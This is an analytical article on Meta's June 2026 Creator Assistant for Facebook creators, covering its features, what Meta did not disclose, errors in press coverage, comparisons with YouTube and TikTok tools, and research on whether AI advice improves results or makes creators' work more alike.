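The 25% is a share of viewing, so dubbing could have increased watch time by more or less than that. Of every 100 hours watched, 25 are in a dubbed language and 75 in the original. If nobody would have watched those 25 hours without the dub, dubbing has increased the creator's watch time by a third, from 75 hours to 100. If all of those viewers would have watched the original with subtitles, the increase is zero. The actual increase is probably between the two, and closer to a third for viewers who don't know the original language.

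The creators in YouTube's average also chose to make and upload their own dubs. Many presumably already had viewers abroad or expected to find them, so other creators may do less well. Oliver's example is even less useful for predicting other creators' results, because he was famous in many countries before he dubbed anything and YouTube picked him as a success story. Meta's dubs are automatic and free, so they should also attract creators with less to gain from dubbing.

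A better test would dub a random selection of reels from creators who want dubbing, then compare their total views in all languages with those of the reels left undubbed. Even this could exaggerate the benefit, because the dubbed reels might take some of their viewers from the undubbed ones. Meta could avoid that problem by showing dubs to a random set of viewers instead, but it would then learn how much more people watch overall and little about which creators benefit.

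The cook can run a small version of the first test because she chooses whether to translate each reel. Before publishing each of her next 40 reels, she could flip a coin and add an English dub only if it comes up heads. She should then compare the two groups by total views, not just the dashboard's count of English views, because some of those viewers might otherwise have watched the Spanish version. The median (the middle reel when each group is ranked by views) is a better measure than the average, which one unusually popular reel could distort. With about 20 reels in each group, a doubling of her usual audience would be easier to detect than a 10% rise, which the normal variation between her reels would probably hide.

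## The launch of Creator Assistant, June 2026

Meta gave the half-billion figure near the end of an announcement on its news site that was mostly about Creator Assistant. It also described the new tool in *Meet Creator Assistant* (2026), a guide on its site for creators.

Creators open the assistant from their dashboard and type a question in everyday language, and it answers using data from their own Facebook presence.

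### What the assistant uses and what it offers

Most of the assistant's information comes from the creator's account. Meta says this includes data on her audience, engagement trends and best-performing posts. She therefore doesn't have to copy figures into the chat or explain what kind of videos she makes, as she would with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The assistant also uses information about what is popular on Facebook. Meta's examples are trending audio, cultural moments and successful styles of content.

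The assistant's advice also depends on the creator's goal, which might be a larger audience, more engagement or monetization. CMOtech US, a marketing technology site, refers to the creator's "stated goals". But Meta says the assistant learns what the creator is working toward "with each interaction", which suggests that it infers the goal at least partly from the creator's questions. A creator who mostly asks about views but wants a steady income should probably mention the income goal in the chat.

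The assistant explains why a reel did well and how a creator's audience has changed, and it suggests ideas, angles and formats for new posts. Creators can also ask it when to post, who follows them and how close they are to qualifying for monetization.

Meta's guide says the assistant's ideas come from what appeals to the creator's own audience, while its announcement says they come from what is trending on Facebook. The assistant can use both, but they may suggest different ideas. For example, a baker's own results might favor another bread recipe when the trends favor a joke set to a popular song. Meta doesn't say how the assistant weighs the two.

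Creators can ask follow-up questions, attach a post so that the answer uses its figures, and explain why a suggestion doesn't suit them. Meta says such feedback helps the assistant adapt to their style. The company also advises creators to treat suggestions as a starting point and use their own judgment.

At launch, Meta presented the assistant as a source of explanations and ideas, and creators still had to make and publish their posts themselves. Meta promised to add features over the following months that would "go beyond insights to help you take action".

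All the goals Meta mentions would benefit both Meta and the creator. The Next Web asked whether such tools help creators build audiences or help Meta keep them posting to its feed, and answered "probably both". Their interests could diverge if a creator would do better to spend her time on YouTube. The assistant, as Meta describes it, has access to her Facebook results, so it would have little basis for recommending that.

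### An example of a session

The questions in this example are slightly reworded from Meta's launch material, and the answers are invented. The user is the baker whose reels usually get 5,000 views but whose rye bread reel got 80,000.

She opens her dashboard, attaches the rye reel and asks why it did better than the others. The assistant says the reel had many shares and high retention, and mostly reached people who don't follow her. It adds that the opening shot of the knife probably stopped people from scrolling past.

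She could have found all the figures in the dashboard, but the assistant saved her the work of picking out the important ones. The remark about the knife is only one explanation that fits those figures.

She asks for a few variations on the idea. The assistant suggests a seeded loaf with the same opening, a sourdough, and a comparison of three crusts. She replies that sourdough takes her two days and she wants something she can film in an afternoon, so the assistant suggests soda bread instead. When she asks what is trending in her niche, it names a song that many food creators are using.

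Next she asks when to post, and the assistant recommends seven in the evening because most of her followers are online then. That might help with a post meant for her followers, but most of the rye reel's viewers don't follow her. Meta doesn't say whether the assistant bases its posting times on followers, all viewers or something else.

Finally, she asks how close she is to qualifying for monetization. This is harder to answer than it looks because creators need an invitation to Facebook's main payment program. Unless the assistant has access to Meta's unpublished criteria, it can tell her only about other ways to earn money, such as subscriptions. Meta doesn't specify which kind of eligibility the assistant can track.

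After she posts the soda bread reel, she can go back to Creator Assistant and ask how it did and what to change next time. Meta recommends this routine and says creators who follow it are "seeing real change in performance". Meta doesn't say how large the change was or how other creators did over the same period.

### Who could use it

Meta first offered the assistant to "eligible creators" in the United States, Canada and India. Creators could check whether they had it by opening the dashboard in the Facebook mobile app.

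Meta said in the guide that Creator Assistant would reach more creators and regions "over the coming weeks", but in the announcement it promised more countries "over the coming months". It did not name the next countries in either post.

Meta's launch posts also didn't specify which languages the assistant could use. This is an important gap for India, where many creators publish in languages other than English. By June, creators there could have Meta dub their reels from Kannada, but the posts didn't make clear whether they could ask the assistant for advice in Kannada.

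Hutchinson's *Meta expands access to Creator Studio app* (2026) reports that Meta opened its new Creator Studio app to iPhone users in the United States and Canada in August. This gave some creators a second way to get AI advice from Meta. MediaPost's *Facebook Begins Rollout Of AI-Powered Creator Studio* (2026) describes the app as a home base for creators who want recommendations from an AI assistant, presumably Creator Assistant. This release did not include India, which was part of the assistant's June launch.

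### What Meta did not disclose

Creator Assistant presumably runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write. Meta did not name the model or say whether the assistant can process the video itself or only the data about it. In the guide, Meta says that attaching a post lets the assistant use "real numbers", but doesn't mention the picture or sound. If the assistant gets only the figures and the caption, it can't detect that the baker's reel opens with a knife unless the caption mentions it. It might still guess from the low number of people who scrolled past that the opening was strong.

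Meta published no measure of the assistant's accuracy. The assistant could misreport a figure, which the baker could catch by checking her dashboard. It could also report every figure correctly but give the wrong reason for her success, which would be much harder to notice. Meta sensibly advises creators to use their own judgment, but it doesn't say how often either mistake happens.

Some creators had evidently used the assistant before the launch, since Meta quotes one, Jen Hamilton, and describes how others who found it useful were using it. Hamilton says she had never known what to do with analytics and appreciates a tool that breaks the numbers down for her. Her comment is evidence that the assistant makes the dashboard easier to understand, but she doesn't say that its advice brought her more viewers. Meta did not say how many creators used it early or whether it compared their results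 with those of similar creators without it.

Meta's announcement and guide also omit the eligibility rules. In the announcement, Meta says the tool "gives every creator a partner", but the guide limits it to eligible creators without defining the term. By contrast, Meta published a minimum of 1,000 followers for dubbing on Facebook. A creator in Toronto who couldn't find the assistant in June couldn't tell whether she needed more followers or just had to wait.

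Meta also didn't explain in its posts how long it keeps creators' conversations with the assistant, whether its staff can read them, or whether it uses them to train AI models. Those conversations might include private information, such as a sponsor's offer or an unannounced series. Meta didn't mention a price or describe the assistant as a paid extra.

### Mistakes in the coverage

iPhone in Canada's *Facebook Expands AI Tools for Creators* (2026) said that the assistant could draft replies to comments in the creator's usual tone, and Particle.news' *Meta Adds Creator Assistant to Facebook, Expands AI Translations* said that it could "draft responses". Neither of Meta's launch posts mentions this ability. According to Hutchinson's *Meta updates creator assistant chatbot* (2026), Meta added replies in the creator's voice in November, so the assistant probably did not offer them as a feature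 in June.

iPhone in Canada also listed caption writing among the assistant's tasks. Meta didn't mention that at launch either, but the claim may have been true in practice, because most chatbots will write a caption if someone asks for one.

Social Media Today mistakenly wrote that the assistant gave advice on both Facebook and Instagram and used trends from across Meta's apps. Hutchinson repeated the claim about the two apps in the same publication in November. Meta's launch posts refer only to the creator's Facebook presence and to trends on Facebook. A creator with 90,000 followers on Instagram and 2,000 on Facebook would therefore get advice based on her smaller audience.

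iPhone in Canada and Particle.news reported that Meta had tested its new tools with a small group of creators and improved how the tools handled slang and dialects. The creators Meta cites make a small test before the launch plausible, but Meta doesn't mention slang or dialects in either of its two posts. The reports may share a source, or one may have copied the other.

The same two reports made mistakes about dubbing. iPhone in Canada presented the additional languages as already available, when Meta had said only that they were coming soon. Particle.news wrote that the translation updates were starting in the United States, Canada and India, but Meta had named those countries only for the assistant.

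Other coverage stayed closer to Meta's announcement. In *Meta's latest AI tool gives creators a 'brainstorming partner'*, Bonk (2026) described Creator Assistant as a tool that analyzes past posts and suggests ideas based on recent trends.

### How it compares with YouTube's and TikTok's tools

YouTube had a similar chatbot, Ask Studio, almost nine months before Meta. TikTok had several AI tools that overlap with Creator Assistant. The table compares Meta's tool with Ask Studio and two of TikTok's.

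| | Meta: Creator Assistant | YouTube: Ask Studio | TikTok: Creative Assistant | TikTok: AI Outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | June 2026 | September 2025 | By October 2023 | October 2025 |
| Information used | The creator's Facebook audience, engagement and posts; her goals; Facebook trends | The creator's channel data; public information on YouTube; YouTube's own guidance | TikTok's data on ads and trends; details the user types in | A written prompt or a trending topic |
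| Main functions | Explains results, suggests posts and posting times, tracks progress toward monetization | Explains results, summarizes comments, suggests ideas, titles and thumbnails, reviews drafts | Suggests ideas, writes ad scripts, explains why ads succeeded | Suggests titles, opening lines and hashtags, and outlines a video |
| Intended users | Eligible creators in the US, Canada and India at launch | Most creators worldwide by November 2026 | Advertisers, brands and creators with Business Accounts | Creators |

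YouTube built Ask Studio into YouTube Studio, its dashboard for creators. Lindsey Gamble's *YouTube Is Testing an AI Creative Partner for Creators Called Ask Studio* reports that creators in the test could choose from three topics: comments, analytics and video ideas. When YouTube (2025) announced the tool at its annual Made on YouTube event, it suggested that creators ask how their last video was doing or what viewers were saying about their editing.

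Meta and YouTube both call their chatbots creative partners and tell creators to ask specific questions and follow up on the answers. YouTube's *Ask Studio*, a guide for beginners, advises creators who want ideas from viewers' comments to name the video and say how many ideas they want. Meta suggests asking for reel ideas based on the month's best results instead of making a general request for ideas. Someone who publishes on both platforms could ask both chatbots many of the same questions.

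At launch, the companies differed most clearly in how they described the use of comments. YouTube offered summaries of what viewers had written, while Meta wrote more generally about engagement and what appeals to an audience. Comments can include viewers' reasons for watching, which figures leave out. If 40 people wrote under the rye reel that they had been looking for a loaf without sugar, their comments would give the baker a better clue to its success than the view rate would. Creator Assistant may have been able to read comments in June, but Meta didn't advertise that ability.

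By November 2026, YouTube's Ask Studio could do considerably more than Meta had announced for Creator Assistant in June. According to YouTube, creators could use it to get feedback on a script or an unpublished video, generate thumbnails, upload up to ten images, and check on a monetization appeal. YouTube had been adding to the tool for more than a year by then, while Meta's June announcement described a new product. Meta's November update closed part of the gap.

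YouTube has also told creators more about how its chatbot works. Ask Studio uses language models, which YouTube doesn't name, and has no access to other channels' private data. YouTube warns that the quality and accuracy of answers may vary, but gives no error rate. It deletes conversations after 30 days. Human reviewers may read conversations, but YouTube first disconnects them from the creator's Google account. The help page is confusing about human support. Creators can type "speak to an agent" to reach a person, but the list of common questions, which may be out of date, has a notice that the tool won't connect them to YouTube support.

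Ask Studio also started small. Search Engine Journal reported that it was first available only in English, to a limited group of creators in the United States. On November 16, 2026, *YouTube expands AI-powered creative chatbot to all mobile users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that it was available on Android and iPhone. The headline's "all" is too broad, because YouTube excludes creators under 18, channels made for children, and official artist channels. Still, YouTube publishes these exclusions, so creators in those groups know why they don't have the tool.

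TikTok's Creative Assistant is older than either chatbot, but its main purpose is advertising. ChannelX (2023), a trade site for online sellers, printed sample prompts with blanks for the brand's name, industry, target audience and benefits to highlight, so users had to supply much of the background that Meta's assistant takes from the account. TikTok (2024) said that the tool was for both brands and creators, though creators needed a Business Account, according to Lindsey Gamble's *TikTok Launches AI Virtual Assistant in TikTok Creative Assistant*. The tool could also use TikTok's own data to explain why certain ads had succeeded. Explaining past results was therefore not new in 2026, but TikTok's tool explained other people's ads rather than the user's own posts.

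TikTok's AI Outline is for creators, but it only helps them plan videos. The company announced it at a summit for American creators in October 2025, The Roznama's *TikTok announces two new AI tools for creators* (2025) reported. A creator enters a prompt or picks a trending topic, and the tool returns titles, hashtags, opening lines and a six-part outline, according to *TikTok unveils new AI tools and boosts revenue share for creators*.

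The closest match may be another TikTok tool, also called Creator Assistant. Lindsey Gamble mentioned it while Ask Studio was still in testing, so TikTok was using the name before Meta launched its chatbot for Facebook. Gamble described it as an AI tool that helps creators improve their content strategy, which is close to Meta's aim, but the description is too brief to show whether the tool analyzes a creator's own results. Meta's *Jumpstart World Building with GenAI-powered tools, featuring Creator Assistant* describes a second Meta product with the same name, an AI tool for building virtual worlds on its Horizon platform. That tool is unrelated to Reels or the Facebook dashboard.

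## Whether the assistant can tell why a post did well

Meta promises that Creator Assistant will help creators "understand the why" behind their results. In its announcement, Meta says creators can now more easily tell which posts did well, but finding out why is still one of the hardest things to do. The Next Web repeated the promise in its headline about an assistant that tells creators "why their content works, not just that it did".

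To explain why a reel did well, the assistant has to estimate how it would have done if it had been different. For example, the baker's rye bread reel might have done as well without the opening shot of the knife, or on another day of the week. Her dashboard has no data on those versions because she never posted them, so the assistant has to estimate from the reels she did post.

### Several causes at once

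Suppose the baker has posted 30 reels in three months. Eight were about bread, and she posted them on Sunday evenings because she bakes bread on Sundays. The other 22 were about cakes, and she posted them on weekdays. If the bread reels got twice as many views, the assistant couldn't tell from her figures whether people prefer bread or just watch more on Sundays. It would need to see some bread reels from weekdays or some cake reels from Sundays, even if it used a better language model.

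Thirty reels are also too few to test a long list of possible causes. Suppose the assistant compares the baker's best reels with the rest on 20 features, such as length, music and tablecloth color, and none of them matters. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a marked difference by luck, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The assistant may then tell her about the difference in tablecloth color without mentioning that the other 19 features showed none.

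The way a creator asks can make this worse. Meta suggests the question "what made that Reel work better than the others?", which implies that something in the reel made the difference. Sometimes the right answer is luck, and Meta doesn't say whether the assistant ever gives that answer.

Other causes don't appear in a creator's data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign altered at most one in 400 recommendations for the users it targeted. Their total use of the platform rose by about 2% during the campaign week, and their use at night rose by nearly 15%. Effects on engagement lasted for several weeks. The paper calls these effects unusually large for such a small change, so most adjustments to ranking probably do less. But a creator with a late-night audience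 could have gained viewers that week and been unable to find the reason in her own data.

Platforms themselves struggle to separate causes. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to feedback between what people watch and what the system shows them next. Other product changes at the same time can also make a platform's own experiments inconclusive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore simulate a platform with artificial users and videos, where researchers can change one rule and hold everything else fixed. The simulation can include creators who plan their posts with a language model, but its results depend on how well the artificial viewers imitate real ones.

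### How much of a hit is luck

An unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, a pattern called regression to the mean. It happens because a reel that does extremely well has usually benefited from good luck as well as good content, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next reel.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a reel's views depend on its content and on luck. Luck here means everything that would change if the creator posted the same content again, including who saw it first, what it competed with and how Facebook ranked videos that week. These influences multiply, so a good start might double the views of a weak reel or a strong one. The model therefore uses the logarithm of views, which turns multiplication into addition.

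Now suppose that content accounts for 30% of the variation in log views among a creator's reels, and luck for the other 70%. If both follow a bell curve and each reel's luck is independent of the last one's, then a repeat of the same content would typically get:

next result = (this result)^0.3

If a reel got 10 times the creator's usual views, a new reel repeating its content would typically get about twice her usual views (10^0.3). If the first reel got a tenth of her usual views, the repeat would typically get about half.

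The baker's reels usually get 5,000 views. If one got 50,000, a second reel on the same idea would typically get 10,000, an 80% drop, even though the content was probably twice as good as her average. If a reel got 500 views, a second on the same idea would typically get 2,500, a fivefold rise without any advice. If she dropped the failed idea and filmed something of her ordinary standard, she could expect about 5,000 views, a tenfold rise. The rye reel got 16 times her usual views, and a repeat of it would typically get about 11,500.

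The 30% is an assumption. Meta doesn't publish such a figure, and it must differ among creators. If a creator's reels are all much alike, luck accounts for more of the differences in how well they do. The table shows how the result changes with this percentage.

| Share of variation due to content | Repeat of a reel that got 10 times the usual views | Repeat of a reel that got a tenth of the usual views | Rise from the poor reel to its repeat |
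| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3 times the usual | 0.8 times the usual | 8-fold |
| 30% | 2 times | 0.5 times | 5-fold |
| 50% | 3.2 times | 0.3 times | 3-fold |
| 70% | 5 times | 0.2 times | 2-fold |

Even at 70%, the repeat of a very poor reel typically gets twice as many views as the original.

This can mislead a creator about the assistant. Her next reel will probably do better after a flop and worse after a hit, so the same advice will look good or bad depending on when she asks for it.

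### The claim of "real change in performance"

Meta says that creators who review each post with the assistant see "real change in performance", but doesn't say whether that means more views, more followers or something else.

Regression to the mean could produce such an improvement if creators mostly use the assistant after disappointing posts. If they mostly use it after hits, their results would tend to fall, and an improvement would be more impressive. Meta doesn't say which posts creators usually ask about. Its sample question is about a reel that did better than the others, but a creator whose views have just dropped sharply also has a strong reason to ask for help.

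The creators who follow Meta's routine are probably not typical either. Someone who studies every post to plan the next one might improve with an ordinary spreadsheet. People who gained nothing from the routine may have given it up, and a comparison limited to those who kept going would then leave them out. The growth in Facebook's video viewing would also have raised many creators' figures whether or not they used the assistant.

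The claim may still be true, and Meta was in a good position to test it. Because it introduced the assistant gradually, it could have randomly chosen which eligible creators got access first and compared them with those still waiting. The comparison should include everyone given access, even those who never opened the tool. Otherwise, the keenest creators would again distort the result. As in a test of dubbing, the comparison could still overstate the benefit if one group drew viewers away from the other.

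*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from people in the industry, mentions an experiment of this kind in which Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. Removing the measures aimed at clickbait and at pages that exist mainly to show ads had the largest effect.

### Testing the assistant's explanations

An explanation can be useful without being certain. The baker has to film something next week, and a pattern in her past results is a sensible place to look for an idea. If viewers leave during the introduction in six reels out of seven, she risks little by trying a shorter one. Meta could also use its data on an enormous number of videos to estimate things she can't learn from 30 reels, such as what share of viewers usually leave during a long introduction. Meta says the assistant draws on Facebook trends but doesn't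 mention estimates of this kind.

Posting several reels on the same idea helps separate the effect of the content from luck. In the 30% example, one reel with 10 times the usual views suggests that the idea itself would get about 2 times the usual views. If five reels on the idea averaged 10 times the usual views on the logarithmic scale, the estimate would rise to nearly 5 times, because five lucky reels in a row are unlikely.

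Facebook's tool for testing captions and cover images gives a more direct comparison. It shows each version to part of the reel's initial audience, then picks a winner after 30 minutes and shows it more widely. The winner is the version with the most plays, according to MediaPost's *Meta Announces Tools To Help Facebook Creators Test, Compare Content*, or the most engagement, according to Social Media Today's looser description.

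Meta also made the test available to companies that build publishing software. *Enabling Developers to Optimize Content Performance* (Adelise, 2023) lists nine measures that this version can use, including comments, shares, 60-second views and average time watched. Choosing the winner by one of these could give a different result from choosing it by plays. A cover that promises a kitchen disaster might get the most plays but a low average time watched, because viewers might leave once they see an ordinary loaf.

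For a small creator, half an hour may not be enough to show which version is better. If four equally good versions each get about 50 plays, the best and worst will typically differ by about 15 plays by chance alone. Facebook would still name a winner, and the baker might wrongly conclude that her audience likes captions with questions in them. Using the winning caption does no harm, but she would need to repeat the test before treating the result as a general rule.

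A short test can also miss later effects. Most participants in *Evaluating for the long term* agreed that the size of an effect often changes after the first few days of an experiment, though they disagreed about how much this would affect decisions. The document also cites earlier work in which signs of quality were associated with lower predicted engagement but could increase the number of people who kept coming back.

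The recommendation system may complicate the test further by choosing different viewers for each version. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes this problem in a field test of more than 1,100 ads on X. X's software selected an audience for each ad, so the results reflected both the ad and the people who saw it. Such a test is useful to an advertiser who wants to know which ad will do best on X, but it is less helpful for finding out why, because an ad could do better by reaching a more interested audience. Adelise doesn't say whether Facebook assigns viewers to versions at random.

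Meta later tried out an automatic version of the tool, "Auto A/B", with some Page managers. According to Social Media Today, it creates variations of a reel's caption, cover "and more", tests them on parts of the audience and distributes the one that performs best. This saves creators work, but they learn little unless Facebook also shows them how the versions differed and how well each one did. Meta's launch posts for Creator Assistant don't mention either tool, so it is unclear whether the assistant can set up a test or use the results.

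To find out whether the assistant's ideas are better than her own, which a caption test can't show, the baker could use the same coin-flip method as the cook with her dubs and choose at random between the assistant's suggestion and an idea of her own. Suppose about two-thirds of her reels get between a third and three times her usual views. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% threshold, she would need about 43 reels of each kind, or seven months at three reels a week. To detect a 10% improvement, she would need nearly 2,300 of each kind, which would take 29 years. Meta could get the same answer in weeks by combining the results of thousands of creators.

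She could also test whether the assistant can predict how a post will do. Hutchinson reported that since the November 2026 update, creators have been able to upload a draft and get feedback before posting it. The baker could upload two finished drafts, ask which will get more views, and then post both unchanged in random order. Over 20 pairs, guessing would be right about 10 times on average, with only about a 2% chance of being right 15 or more times. A good score wouldn't prove that the assistant's explanations are correct, but a score near 10 would be a reason to distrust them.

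### Trials of AI advice

There seems to be no published field experiment on whether AI advice helps creators. The closest evidence comes from small businesses in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners through Facebook ads. After surveying the owners three times about their revenue and profit, they randomly assigned 322 of them to get a WhatsApp chatbot that used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The chatbot answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 got links to business guides, which earlier research suggested they would hardly use. Only one participant later mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business.

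Four more surveys followed over about two months. The researchers detected no average effect of the chatbot on a combined index of revenue and profit. They estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

The average hid a difference between stronger and weaker businesses. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who started in the lower half did nearly 10% worse because of the chatbot, while those in the upper half may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss, below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and 0.09 for the gain.

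Regression to the mean can't explain this difference. Businesses that were doing badly before the trial would tend to recover somewhat on their own, but the researchers compared two groups that both included such businesses.

The trial also shows that a comparison without a control group can mislead. According to the appendix by Otis and colleagues, average monthly profit among owners with the chatbot rose 37%, from 19,010 Kenyan shillings before the trial to 25,987 afterward, while profit in the control group rose 28%, from 20,097 shillings to 25,699. An advertisement could have cited only the first increase and truthfully said that users were seeing real change.

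Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, nearly two dozen suggestions each on average, but they followed different suggestions. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend on advertising, which can lose money in a business that needs neither. Stronger owners picked more specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car wash detergent that customers wanted. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the result.

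The same thing could happen with creators. General advice such as "use a trending song" may suit one baker's videos but spoil another's quiet, careful ones, and a beginner may find it harder to tell whether it suits hers. But the Kenyan chatbot had only what owners typed, while Creator Assistant has the creator's own figures, and language models have improved greatly since 2023. Bad advice may also do less harm to a creator, who loses an afternoon on a failed reel, than to a business owner whose failed price cut reduces income from every sale.

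A much larger experiment did involve creators, but it tested AI-written titles. In *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied more than 2 million people who posted on a short-video platform in Asia during two weeks in August 2023. The platform offered a random half of them, about a million, an AI-written title for each new video, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Videos from that half got 1.6% more valid watches (at least seven seconds of viewing for most videos), and total viewing time rose by 0.9%.

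Most of the gain apparently came from giving titles to videos that would have had none. Before the experiment, only about 61% of videos had a title. Viewers barely noticed the titles, which appeared in small type at the bottom of the screen, but the recommendation system used them to match videos to suitable viewers. A creator probably wouldn't have learned that the title mattered by asking her viewers why they had watched.

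Access to the AI title tool reduced valid watches by 37.9% for videos whose creators would have written a title anyway. Creators who heavily rewrote the AI's suggestion did better than those who accepted it unchanged and those who wrote a title alone. But creators chose how much to rewrite, so some of that advantage may reflect the care they took over the whole video. Some of the 1,925 survey respondents said the suggestions had inspired them to write better titles of their own, which is close to how Meta tells creators to use its assistant.

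Better text doesn't always lead to better results. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that AI on a petition website changed what people wrote but not how their petitions fared.

The studies also differ on who benefits. Less skilled creators gained more than others from the AI-written titles, whereas the weaker businesses in Kenya lost. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study by Jiang in which generative AI widened the gaps in performance and productivity between low- and high-ability creators, though that study was about using AI to produce content. The type of help may explain some of the disagreement. Less skilled creators often left the title blank, so almost any relevant title was an improvement. The Kenyan owners had to choose among many suggestions, some of them harmful. Creators who use Creator Assistant have to make the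 same kind of choice.

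## Whether shared advice makes creators' work more alike

Advice that helps one creator could make Facebook duller if thousands of creators follow it. When Creator Assistant launched, Social Media Today warned that prompts to post about trending topics could make content "more generic" and "homogenize content approaches to some degree". Bonk was more concerned that individual creators might embarrass themselves by constantly chasing what is viral.

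### How advice could strengthen a trend

Suppose 2% of this week's food reels use a certain song. A fifth of food creators ask the assistant for ideas, it suggests the song to half of them, and a fifth of those use it. That adds another 2% of creators, so the song's share roughly doubles. The next week the song looks twice as popular because of the assistant's own advice, which gives the assistant more reason to suggest it. The trend fades when viewers tire of the song and stop watching.

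Creators copied trends long before they had chatbots. In the simulations in *T-RECS* (2021), creators who adapted to what users liked made a narrower range of things over time, even when the platform recommended items at random. An assistant could speed up this narrowing by telling creators about trends they would otherwise have missed.

Recommending what is common might also be right. In *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation*, Paekivi and Karjus (2026) studied 9,654 videos from 30 Estonian brands and organizations. They used an AI model to label features such as tone, setting and type of sound, then counted how many of each video's features matched the most common choice. Videos with 6.5 percentage points more overlap with the whole collection got about 33% more likes than expected for their age and the account's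 follower count. Similarity to the account's own usual style mattered less, as videos with 7.9 points more overlap with that style got about 18% more likes.

These are correlations among brands, so they don't show that a baker would gain by imitating other bakers. Some common choices also went with fewer likes. Most videos made for the typical purpose, promotion, would probably have done better as entertainment, according to the researchers' model. An assistant designed with this in mind would recommend a few specific habits, such as speaking in the video, and leave other choices to the creator.

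Meta's answer is that the assistant also draws on each creator's own audience, and that creators should add their own voice. Tailoring advice to the audience should keep a baker from getting the same ideas as a comedian, but it does less to separate two bakers whose viewers like the same things. The advice could therefore make reels on the same subject more alike, while reels on different subjects stay distinct.

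The number of creators who follow the advice matters too. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. In its simplest form, diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen posts contain different ideas:

diversity = (1 − x)² × D₀ + x² × D₁ + 2x(1 − x) × D₀₁

Here x is the share of posts made with the assistant. The chance that two posts differ is D₀ if both were made without it, D₁ if both were made with it, and D₀₁ if only one was. Suppose D₀ and D₀₁ are both 95%, but D₁ is 80% because the assistant repeats suggestions.

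| Share of posts made with the assistant | Chance that two posts differ |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 91.3% |
| 100% | 80% |

Most of the loss in diversity comes after many posts already use the assistant, so a small trial could miss it. Diversity could even rise at first. If assisted posts differed from unassisted ones 99% of the time, diversity would be 95.7% when a fifth of posts used the assistant, then fall to 80% when all of them did.

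If Meta's Creator Assistant gives most weight to trends, the posts it helps creators make will vary little. If it gives most weight to what sets each creator's audience apart, those posts could be more varied than the ones creators would have made by copying each other.

### Experiments with AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, with access to one story idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers could use AI.

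Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness here meant roughly how publishable the story was. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained little.

The stories written with access to AI were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, by comparing each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one AI idea and by 0.72 when they could get up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower selection of stories.

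A replication in *Epitome* (2025) had similar results. The stories were more novel and useful, but 9–11% more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The work of people who used AI was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people who didn't, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The loss of diversity is large, but the estimate comes from only six comparisons.

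Not every experiment has found that AI makes people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Those who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than the control group. A random pair of their ideas would differ more than a random pair from the control group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect.

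Part of the disagreement may come from how people use the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the work between people and AI. Some participants wrote stories of three to five sentences, and others explained a strange event, such as stars disappearing one by one. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, the explanations were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less diverse. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI did the writing. It fell most in a simulation of users who copied the AI's answers.

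At launch, Creator Assistant suggested ideas and left the filming to creators, which is the less worrying way to divide the work. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a mixture of five AI models with varied personas usually preserved more diversity than a single model. Meta could similarly vary the assistant's instructions from one creator to another.

Rewards can also affect how similar AI-assisted work is. In two experiments reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a sales pitch for a camera. They randomly chose who could use OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and who could earn a bonus for originality instead of quality. Work done with AI was significantly more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons. The originality bonus made the AI-assisted pitches more diverse on six of seven measures, but they were still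 less diverse than pitches people wrote alone. The bonus had no clear effect on the stories.

People who kept less of the AI's text produced more varied work, and those with more experience with AI tended to keep more. Facebook pays for views, so creators have a reason to be original only when originality attracts viewers. Meta says it favors original work, but a baker who films her own version of a popular joke has presumably made an original reel by Meta's definition.

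None of these experiments closely matches Creator Assistant, because the AI in them had no data on current trends or on each person's audience. The worry that shared advice will make creators' work more alike stems from the trends, while Meta bases its reply on the audience data.

### Evidence from platforms

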